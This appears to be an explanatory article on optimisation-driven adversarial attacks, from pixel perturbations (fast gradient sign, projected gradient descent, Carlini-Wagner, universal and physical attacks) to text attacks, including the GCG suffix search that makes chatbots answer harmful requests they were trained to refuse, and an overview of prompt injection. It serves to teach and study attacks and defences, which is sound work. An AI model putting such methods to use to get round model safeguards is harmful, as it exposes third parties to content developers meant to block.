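# Gradient-based and optimisation-driven attacks on AI models: how they work and why new variants keep appearing

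## What is an adversarial attack on an AI model?

An adversarial attack on an AI model is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail by giving it an input chosen or altered for that purpose. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the stock example of a network that labels a photograph of a panda correctly, then returns a different label after somebody changes the pixels very slightly, although the two pictures look the same to a person. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and chatbots can be attacked in the same way. An attack may make a speech recogniser transcribe words that nobody spoke, or make a chatbot answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse.

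Many people search for such inputs by hand. In an optimisation-driven attack, a program searches for them. It scores an input by how close the input comes to causing the wrong behaviour, changes it, scores it again, and repeats. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field posted between 2021 and July 2024. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), intended to give security engineers and machine learning researchers shared terms.

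### A classifier with four pixels

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, and a classifier does arithmetic on that list. Take a toy classifier that sorts black-and-white photographs into "day" and "night". Each photograph has four pixels, two of sky and two of ground, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier computes two scores. The "day" score is 3 times the left sky pixel plus 3 times the right sky pixel. The "night" score is 2 plus the two ground pixels, because street lamps light the ground after dark. The classifier picks the label with the higher score. The multipliers and the added 2 are the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

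Suppose the sky pixels are 0.5 and 0.6 and the ground pixels are 0.7 and 0.5. The "day" score is 3.3 and the "night" score is 3.2, so the model correctly labels the image "day", but by a margin of only 0.1.

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a chosen target output. For this classifier, the loss can simply be the other label's score minus the target label's score. With "night" as the target, the loss is 3.3 − 3.2 = 0.1, and the label flips once the loss drops below zero. Large networks usually use a loss computed from probabilities, which serves the same purpose.

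The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each part of the input, showing how the loss changes when that part changes slightly. If brightening a sky pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.03, the slope for that pixel is +3. If brightening a ground pixel by the same amount lowers the loss by 0.01, its slope is −1.

| Pixel | Original brightness | Slope of the loss | Altered brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
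| Sky, left | 0.50 | +3 | 0.48 |
| Sky, right | 0.60 | +3 | 0.58 |
| Ground, left | 0.70 | −1 | 0.72 |
| Ground, right | 0.50 | −1 | 0.52 |

Developers and attackers both try to lower a loss, but they change different numbers. In training, developers hold the photographs fixed and change the weights, with the correct label as the target. Here the loss for the target "day" is −0.1. Raising both sky weights from 3 to 3.1 lifts the "day" score to 3.41 and lowers the loss to −0.21. Training repeats such adjustments over many labelled photographs.

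An attacker leaves the weights at 3 and changes the photograph, with a wrong label as the target. For example, in the last column of the table, the attacker darkens each sky pixel by 0.02 and brightens each ground pixel by 0.02. The "day" score falls to 3.18, the "night" score rises to 3.24, and the classifier returns "night", although the photograph looks the same to a person. The direction of the changes matters as much as their size. If the attacker darkens one sky pixel and brightens the other, and does the same to the ground pixels, the effects cancel and the loss stays at 0.1.

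### Attacks on a finished model

The toy attack happens after training. NIST's taxonomy classifies it as an evasion attack, as distinct from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding bad examples to the training data. The standard example of poisoning is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which kept learning from what Twitter users wrote to it. Microsoft took it down in 2016 after less than 24 hours.

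Another family of attacks tries to extract information from a model without changing its behaviour. Some recover training data or establish whether a particular person's record was in it, and others reconstruct the model's weights or design. Extraction matters to evasion mainly as a first step, because an attacker who has copied a model can study the copy at leisure. Otherwise, poisoning and extraction are separate subjects with their own defences. Evasion requires only a finished model and control over its inputs.

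### The threat model

Whether a model is secure depends on which attackers it must withstand. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what they may change and by how much, how much access they have, and how many attempts they get.

NIST sorts attackers' goals by the kind of damage. The attacker may want to stop others from using a system, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information. For models that generate text or images, NIST adds misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on outputs. Fooling a classifier falls under wrong outputs, and the attacker may need a particular wrong label or accept any. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, add that a sensible attacker wants a confident mistake, because a developer can undo a narrow one by shifting the threshold. In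 the toy attack, "night" wins by only 0.06, so a rule that "night" must lead by at least 0.1 would restore the right label.

The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make to an input. The number means little unless the method of measurement is also given. The toy attack has size 0.02 if measured by the largest change to any pixel, and 0.08 if the changes to all four pixels are added together. For inputs other than images, the limits depend on the type of input. Biggio and colleagues attacked malware detectors that classify PDF files by counting the keywords that describe each file's contents. Removing objects from a PDF tends to break it, but adding them is easy, so their attacker could only add objects, and the budget was the number of added keywords. With 5 to 10 added keywords, malicious files almost always got past a linear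 classifier, which adds up weighted inputs as the day-and-night classifier does. This kind of budget has little meaning for a chatbot, because users can type anything.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and can compute gradients. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. At one level those outputs include the model's scores, and at the other they include only the final label or text. Scores make a large difference because the attacker can use them to tell that a change has helped even when the label stays the same.

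Black-box attackers usually know more about their target than the name suggests. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training pictures showed animals. The attacker can collect similar pictures and train a surrogate model, which stands in for the target and can be inspected. An attack developed on the surrogate may transfer, meaning that it also works on the target. In the PDF experiments, attacks using a surrogate trained on only 100 files did nearly as well as attacks with full knowledge of the detector.

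Researchers often assume that an attacker has white-box access to a model, although few real attackers have such access to a company's model. They follow an old rule of cryptography, which Nasr and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883: assume that the enemy knows the design. A defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand those who know less. But a successful white-box attack is little evidence of how often real attackers will try one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages whose classifier had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, all made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

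Attacks vary widely in how many queries they need. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000. Attacks on text can need far more. Nasr and colleagues report that a well-known 2023 search for a short string of text that changes a language model's response ran for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total. A provider can cap queries or close suspicious accounts, but this doesn't stop an attacker who works privately on a surrogate model and sends only the finished result.

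### Static tests, adaptive attacks and success rates

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to defeat the particular defence it faces. The toy classifier shows how much their results can differ. Suppose the budget is 0.03 per pixel, and the developer adds a defence that rounds every brightness to the nearest 0.05 before computing the scores. The altered photograph from the table rounds back to exactly the original, and the label is "day" again. The defence would get a perfect score on a static test consisting of this one attack. An attacker who knows about the rounding changes each pixel by 0.03 instead. The sky pixels, now 0.47 and 0.57, round to 0.45 and 0.55; the ground pixels, now 0.73 and 0.53, round to 0.75 and 0.55. The rounding has increased each change from 0.03 to 0.05. "Day" now scores 3.0 and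 "night" scores 3.3, so the label is "night".

Studies usually report results as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of target tasks on which at least one attempt works. Say an attacker tries ten alterations on each of 100 photographs, and on 60 of them exactly one alteration succeeds. The rate is 6% per attempt and 60% per photograph, so a single figure is hard to interpret unless the study says which rate it is. Even clearly labelled rates are not always comparable. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences using the benchmarks from each defence's original evaluation and some of their own, and they warn against ranking the defences by the results. Red-teaming, the authorised testing of a system by people or programs acting as its adversaries, uses the same vocabulary.

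### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. An attacker can therefore define a loss for text too, by choosing a response and measuring how unlikely the model is to produce it. These attacks fall into two groups that differ in who is attacking whom.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to provide what its developer trained it to refuse. Any harm falls on third parties or the public. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many different requests with little change.

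In a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. An outsider hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Nasr and colleagues list typical consequences: leaked private data, deleted or altered files, emails that the user never authorised. Vassilev and colleagues put the weakness down to the fact that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. (NIST's full name for this attack is indirect prompt injection. It also speaks of direct prompt injection, where users override the instructions of whoever built the application.)

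The distinction affects how a provider can respond. It can ban an account for repeated jailbreak attempts, but doing so after a prompt injection would punish the user for someone else's attack.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli date the start of the field to 2004, with attacks on spam filters. They call it a misconception that the field began with the discovery of adversarial examples for neural networks, which drew wide attention in 2014, though many papers date it from that discovery. Early in 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming described how he had used one learning filter to attack another through an automated black-box search. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with some random words added, and trained an "evil" filter on what got through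 until it had found the best words to add. Later that year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and then Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past linear classifiers while keeping the message readable to people. Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, wrote that a filter's performance could degrade rapidly once adversaries learned to defeat it, and that the only remedy was to rebuild it repeatedly by hand.

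In 2013 two groups independently found that gradients could be used to attack a much wider range of models. Biggio and colleagues fixed a budget and followed the gradient of the classifier's score as far as the budget allowed, a method that applies to any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input. Besides the PDF detectors, they made a digit classifier take a handwritten 3 for a 7. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead fixed the wrong label: for a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r. They applied this to deep networks, which had recently become the best image classifiers available, and coined the term "adversarial examples". In the examples they displayed, one network labelled every altered picture as an ostrich, after changes that averaged 0.0065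 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the images hardly readable, but it was never right after crafted changes roughly a sixteenth as large. Szegedy and colleagues had to solve a new optimisation problem for each picture. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much quicker way to use the gradient.

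## How does a gradient show an attacker which way to change an input?

The sign of each slope in a gradient shows whether a small increase in that part of the input would raise or lower the loss. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the sign is all they need. It gives the direction for each pixel, and the budget gives the distance. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014:

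x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. Goodfellow and colleagues measure the loss against the correct label, so the attacker adds the change to increase the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label measures the loss against that label and subtracts the change to reduce it. The attack on the day-and-night classifier used this second method, with ε = 0.02.

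The attacker can ignore the size of the slopes because each pixel has its own allowance. A sky pixel matters three times as much as a ground pixel, but the attacker still gains nothing by leaving part of the ground pixel's allowance unused. On a linear classifier, no other change within the limit does more damage.

The method is fast because the attacker gets all the slopes at once. A network computes its output layer by layer from the input. Backpropagation, which developers use in training, works backwards from the loss through the same layers and gives a slope for every number in the input. Estimating the slopes by nudging one pixel at a time would take a separate run of the network for each pixel.

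### Ten thousand small changes

With many more inputs than four pixels, tiny changes can add up to enough to flip a model's answer. For example, a linear classifier might have 10,000 inputs, with weights that are a mix of 0.01 and −0.01, and answer "yes" if its score is above zero. Suppose a picture scores +2. The attacker changes every input by 0.03, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, so all 10,000 together lower it by 3, to −1, and the answer becomes "no".

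Now suppose every input still moves by 0.03, but up or down at random. About half the moves raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical total change is 0.0003 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.03, and the score stays close to 2. This is 100 times smaller than the change of 3 in the worst direction, and that factor of 100 is the square root of the number of inputs. Shifting the score by 2 with random signs would typically require moving each input by about 2, which is twice the whole range from black to white, whereas in the worst direction anything over 0.02 is enough.

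Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same square-root rule holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two labels curves only gently. Their estimates fitted the deep networks they tested. They also considered an attacker limited to a small, randomly chosen set of directions. With 100 directions out of 10,000, the attacker needs a change only about ten times as large as the smallest one that works. So a classifier can resist random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker with limited control.

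Goodfellow and colleagues first tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. That is a large change, a quarter of the brightness range, though people can still read the digits. A small neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the digits altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a much larger network that classified photographs, they showed an example with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, but other researchers dispute this explanation.

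### Projected gradient descent

A slope describes the loss only near the point where the attacker measured it, and the loss may bend further away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are much less linear along the direction of the fast gradient sign method than along a random one. A single large step can therefore overshoot, or change some pixels in the wrong direction.

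Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient before each one. If a step pushes a pixel outside the budget, the program moves it back to the nearest allowed value, a correction called projection. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) repeated the gradient-sign step in this way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started the search from random points within the budget and made PGD the standard test of a defence.

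Take an image of just two pixels, both at 0.50, with a budget of 0.10 and a step of 0.06. Each pixel must stay between 0.40 and 0.60. The attacker wants to raise the loss against the correct label. Assume that the gradient has the signs in the second column:

| Step | Signs of the gradient | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, + | (0.56, 0.56) | (0.56, 0.56) |
| 2 | +, − | (0.62, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.50) |
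| 3 | +, − | (0.66, 0.44) | (0.60, 0.44) |
| 4 | +, − | (0.66, 0.38) | (0.60, 0.40) |

After the first step, the slope for the second pixel changes sign, so the search lowers that pixel to 0.40. The fast gradient sign method would have used the first pair of signs for the whole budget and stopped at (0.60, 0.60), with the second pixel at the wrong end of its range.

Repeated steps can still get stuck, because a curved loss may have several peaks within the budget and a search that always climbs ends on whichever is nearby. Attackers deal with this by using random restarts, which means running the search from several random starting points and keeping the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of a handful of images and found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though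 they could not rule out a rare, much higher peak that such searches miss.

How much extra steps and restarts help an attacker depends on the target. Mądry and colleagues tested two networks that they had trained to resist attack. The first, a digit classifier, was right on 95.6% of images after a single step, 93.2% after 40 steps, and 90.4% after 40 steps with 20 restarts. The second, which classified small colour photographs, was right on 56.1% after one step and 45.8% after 20, so testing it with one step alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

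The gap between one step and repeated steps is far wider when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked an ordinary network on 1,000 photographs that it had labelled correctly. When any wrong label counted as success, one step always succeeded, given a large enough ε. When the attack had to produce a wrong label chosen at random, one step succeeded on 2% of the photographs and repeated steps on 99%. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack on image models, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

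### Measuring the size of a change

Both methods limit the largest change to any single pixel, a measure written L∞ ("L-infinity"). The main alternative, L2, is straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on the day-and-night classifier has an L∞ size of 0.02 and an L2 size of 0.04, compared with 0.03 and 3 for the attack on 10,000 inputs.

The best attack depends on how the size of the change is measured. An L2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so the attacker makes the largest changes where the slopes are steepest. With an L2 limit of 0.04, the best attack on the day-and-night classifier darkens each sky pixel by 0.027 and brightens each ground pixel by only 0.009. This lowers the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.16 when every pixel moves by 0.02.

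Neither measure matches human perception well. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, an L2 size of 3 could mean a faint haze, with every pixel off by 0.03, or nine pixels switched from black to white, which anyone would see. L∞ distinguishes these two cases, but it depends only on the largest change. Its value is 0.03 whether one pixel has changed by that amount or all of them have, and whether the changes look like fine grain or form a recognisable shape. Both measures can also be large for changes that viewers hardly notice. For example, sliding a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a pixel on a sharp edge from black to white, which is the largest L∞ change possible.

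Carlini and Wagner acknowledged early on that no distance measure captures perceived similarity perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues left better measures to future work. The two standard measures are still used largely because they are easy to compute and allow comparison with earlier results. They also need sensible budgets. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, making it impossible for any classifier to get it right.

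### The smallest change that works

PGD spends a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues had done in 2013. Their program minimises a sum:

size of the change + c × loss

The number c sets how heavily the loss counts. If c is too small, the search leaves the picture unchanged. If it is too large, the search moves towards the wrong label regardless of how much the picture changes. The program tries different values to find the smallest that works.

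The main improvement over earlier attacks was the choice of loss. Carlini and Wagner subtracted the target label's score from the highest score among the other labels and set any negative result to zero. With only two labels, this is the loss of the day-and-night classifier with a floor at zero. The floor is useful because, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the loss is zero once the target label has the highest score, so the search then only has to shrink the change to the input.

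Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probabilities that a network computes from its scores. If a network is very confident, these probabilities barely change when the input does. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 20 points. Its probability is 99.9999998%. If the attacker cuts the lead to 19, the probability is still 99.9999994%. A computer working at ordinary precision rounds both to 1 and computes a slope of zero. The difference in scores still reflects the attacker's progress, because it has fallen by a full point.

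Even where the slope doesn't vanish, it can change so much during the search that c is hard to set. Carlini and Wagner found that a probability-based loss had an average slope of about one millionth near the original picture and one half near the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to get the search moving is therefore about a million times too large by the end. On handwritten digits, cross-entropy still reached the chosen label every time, but its changes were on average about a quarter larger than those made with the new loss.

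Flat slopes could also make a network look secure. Several earlier attacks failed on networks trained with a defence called defensive distillation because the slopes had rounded to zero, but the new attack succeeded on every image. On ordinary networks, its L2 version found changes between a tenth and a half the size of those from the best earlier attacks. For one photograph classifier, Carlini and Wagner could produce any label they wanted by altering only the last binary digit of each pixel's value. The attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per picture.

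The choice of loss does not always matter so much. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their network for colour photographs, accuracy fell to 46.8% with Carlini and Wagner's loss, close to the 45.8% they got with cross-entropy.

### One change for many pictures

All these attacks compute a new change for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a classifier on most pictures. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) treats it as an ordinary perturbation with the added constraint that it must be the same for every input. To find one, the attacker can average the loss over many pictures and follow the gradient of that average.

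*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that builds a single perturbation from a collection of pictures. The program adds the current perturbation to each picture in turn and checks the model's label. If the label hasn't changed, the program finds the smallest extra change that would flip it, adds this to the perturbation, and brings the total back within the size limit. It goes through the collection repeatedly until the perturbation changes the label on a large enough share of the pictures.

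"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes using 10,000 photographs to build one perturbation for each of six networks, then testing it on 50,000 other photographs. With each pixel changed by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255, the perturbations changed the label on 78% to 94% of the new photographs, depending on the network. In a separate comparison on one network, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same L2 size changed 10%. A perturbation built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, changed another network's label on more than 30% of new photographs.

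Many of the perturbations also transferred to other networks. The one built for the VGG-19 network changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five. An attacker could therefore do all the optimisation in advance on a surrogate model, then add the same pattern to every picture.

### Physical objects

An attacker who alters a real object does not control the camera. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* showed that some adversarial pictures still fooled a classifier when printed and photographed. Pictures made in one step survived this better than pictures made in many steps, probably because repeated steps tie the change more closely to exact pixel values. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reported that moving the camera nearer or further away severely disrupted most attacks.

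Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this objection by including changes of view in the search. At each step, their program simulates the object under a random sample of conditions, averages the loss over them, and adjusts the object's colours to improve the average, so the colours can't depend on one angle or distance. The conditions also included lighting, background, camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer. They measured the size of the change in a colour space designed to match human perception, which avoids some of the faults of raw pixel values.

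They chose a wrong label at random for a toy turtle and another for a baseball, printed altered versions of both objects, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier had always labelled unaltered prints correctly. It gave the altered turtle the chosen label, rifle, in 82 photographs, another wrong label in 16, and the correct label in 2. It gave the altered baseball the chosen label, espresso, in 59, another wrong label in 31, and the correct label in 10. Two objects are a small sample, but in a simulation with 200 combinations of object and wrong label, the classifier gave the chosen label in an average of 83.4% of views. The change generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions.

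A product may contain much more than a classifier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks used stickers, developed on surrogate models, that were meant to keep the car from detecting a stop sign or a speed limit sign. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. In some cases, though, an attack worked every time against a particular car's sign-recognition function.

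Wang and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it works at all 20 only 12% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. With only a 10% chance at each moment, a fake sign would succeed 88% of the time.

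Success rates against a classifier alone are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a car. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports success close to 80% for altered signs printed on A4 paper, with white-box access, but the targets were sign classifiers without such a memory.

### Predicting the gradient

The backward pass that computes the gradient takes time, and developers who generate adversarial examples in bulk for testing or training must repeat it for each one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the gradient instead from hidden states, the intermediate numbers a network produces as it processes an input. Ciosek and colleagues collected hidden states together with the true gradients and fitted a linear formula that estimates the gradients from the hidden states. The attack then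 runs only the early part of the forward pass, applies the formula, and uses the signs of the result.

The tests covered three language models. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which an attacker with white-box access can alter slightly, much like the pixels of an image. An attack succeeded if the model answered a harmful request that it had otherwise refused. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The success rate is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

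| Method | Success rate | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|
| One step, exact gradient | 12.6% | 0.65 |
| One step, predicted gradient | 6.8% | 4.11 |
| Ten steps, exact gradient | 35.6% | 0.18 |
| Ten steps, predicted gradient | 3.9% | 0.25 |

For a single step, prediction halves the success rate but makes each attempt about twelve times faster, so successes per second rise by 532%. Over ten steps the advantage mostly disappears, and Ciosek and colleagues suspect this is because errors build up from step to step.

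In a separate test on a different model, the predicted signs were right only about 59% to 65% of the time, but that can be enough. If an attacker gets 60% of the signs right for the 10,000-input classifier, 6,000 moves lower the score and 4,000 raise it. The score falls by 2,000 × 0.0003 = 0.6, which is a fifth of the fall with every sign right but twenty times what random signs typically achieve.

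The method has limits. On JailbreakBench, a second set of harmful requests, the predicted gradient never worked against Qwen3-4B, while one step using the exact gradient succeeded on 6% of requests. The formula is specific to one model and one kind of request. Fitting it took about three to four minutes in the cases that Ciosek and colleagues timed, so it saved time overall only after roughly 1,300 to 2,100 attacks. Altered embeddings also generally don't correspond to any text, so an attacker usually couldn't type them into a chatbot.

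## How can gradients be used when the input is text?

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands, so an attacker has to replace one whole token with another and can't make a small change like brightening a pixel by 1%. The loss does have a gradient with respect to the tokens' embeddings, but a step along it almost always produces a vector that isn't the embedding of any token.

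Take a toy film-review classifier in which each word's embedding is a single number. The attacker may replace one word, "film", and the loss is the squared distance between the new word's number and 1. "Film" sits at 0, so the loss is 1 and its slope is −2. An attacker free to pick any number would follow the slope to 1, where the loss is zero, but no word sits there. What the attacker can do is estimate the effect of each available word, by multiplying the slope by the distance to that word:

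| Replacement | Embedding | Loss estimated from the slope | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| story | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| plot | 0.9 | −0.80 | 0.01 |
| popcorn | 2.5 | −4.00 | 2.25 |
| dull | −0.5 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The estimate is accurate for nearby words but not for distant ones. "Popcorn" has the best estimate, but swapping it in more than doubles the loss. The slope does correctly rule out "dull", and an attacker who runs the classifier on the two words with the best estimates will find "plot". The best-known gradient attacks on text also use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then run the model to choose among them.

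### From single letters to whole prompts

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping single letters. The target was a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. One forward and one backward pass gave an estimate for every possible swap at every position. Changing at most a tenth of the letters fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9. In one case, changing a single letter moved a story from world news to science and technology. Human readers' accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.5% to 85.7%.

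Replacing whole words was much harder, because a different word usually changes the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements close in meaning to the original, they fooled a film-review classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short sequence of tokens that would produce a chosen output when added to any input, like a universal perturbation for images. They did not try to preserve a particular text. One target model classified whether a second sentence follows from a first. On pairs where it does, triggers cut the model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The triggers also transferred to other models on every task tested.

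The next step was *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which studied what language models had learned in training, not how to attack them. It used a gradient-guided search to write fill-in-the-blank prompts that drew out this knowledge. The search shortlists tokens by slope and then measures the loss for each one on the shortlist, as in the film-review example.

These methods did poorly against chatbots. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two of the best search methods of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chat model. With thirty tokens to optimise, neither method got Vicuna to produce a chosen toxic phrase more than 8% of the time.

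That could have meant that the model was robust or that the searches were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions. They tried up to a million short token sequences on GPT-2, an older and simpler model, until they found some that made it produce a very unlikely word. They then tested whether the two searches could make it produce the same word. ARCA passed 11% of the tests and GBDA passed 3%. When the searches could use ten times as many tokens, ARCA passed 31% and GBDA passed 10%. Both searches missed attacks that existed, so their failure on Vicuna did not show that Vicuna was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed.

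### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. GCG is a suffix attack, meaning it leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for a string of tokens to add after it.

The search needs a target output. A complete answer would be a poor one, because a request has many possible answers. Zou and colleagues instead chose an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. They found that a model that has begun a reply this way tends to carry on with it. The restatement is there because a suffix could otherwise get agreement by changing the subject. The loss is:

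−log(probability that the reply begins with the chosen opening)

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The whole opening has a probability of 0.04, and the loss is 3.22. If a swap in the suffix raises the first probability to 0.4, the opening's probability rises to 0.16 and the loss falls to 1.83. The model would still usually begin some other way, but the lower loss shows that the swap helped. This measure is often called a token-forcing loss.

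At each step, GCG computes a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix. It uses these slopes to shortlist tokens for each position, draws a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest measured loss. AutoPrompt works nearly the same way, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there.

GCG needs a shortlist because there are too many possible swaps to test them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 different single swaps, and there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. Zou and colleagues tested 256,000 candidates in a whole run, 512 at each of 500 steps, which is less than half the number needed to test every swap for a single step. A universal suffix requires more tests because each candidate has to be tried on several requests. With 25 requests,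 the total can reach 6.4 million tests.

GCG runs take time even on small models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran GCG on models with only about four billion weights. Each run on one task took about an hour and a half on a data-centre chip, and each string meant to work across 18 tasks took about 22 hours.

Considering every position at once made a large difference on hard targets. GCG made Vicuna-7B output 88% of the target harmful sentences word for word, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, the figures were 57% and 3%. Zou and colleagues also optimised one suffix per model on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. These results confirmed the conjecture of Carlini and colleagues for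 small open models.

### Do the strings transfer to other models?

The result that drew most attention was that the attack also worked on models whose weights Zou and colleagues could not see. They optimised suffixes on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on commercial chatbots. Counting a request as a success if any one of several suffixes worked, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The best single suffix succeeded on 47.4% for GPT-3.5 and 34.5% for GPT-4. Zou and colleagues pointed out that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have made it an unusually good surrogate for OpenAI's models.

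Later tests found transfer much less reliable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the method and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the GPT-3.5 result but saw little transfer to GPT-4. On three of the open models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco did not raise the share of harmful answers. Suffixes made for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 didn't even work on the 13-billion-weight version. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not dependably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

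How well an attack string transfers depends heavily on the target model. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) made strings on each of five open models and tried them on the other four. Strings made on other models worked on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna, but on at most 1% of requests to Llama 2. A high transfer rate may therefore show only that the target is easy to attack.

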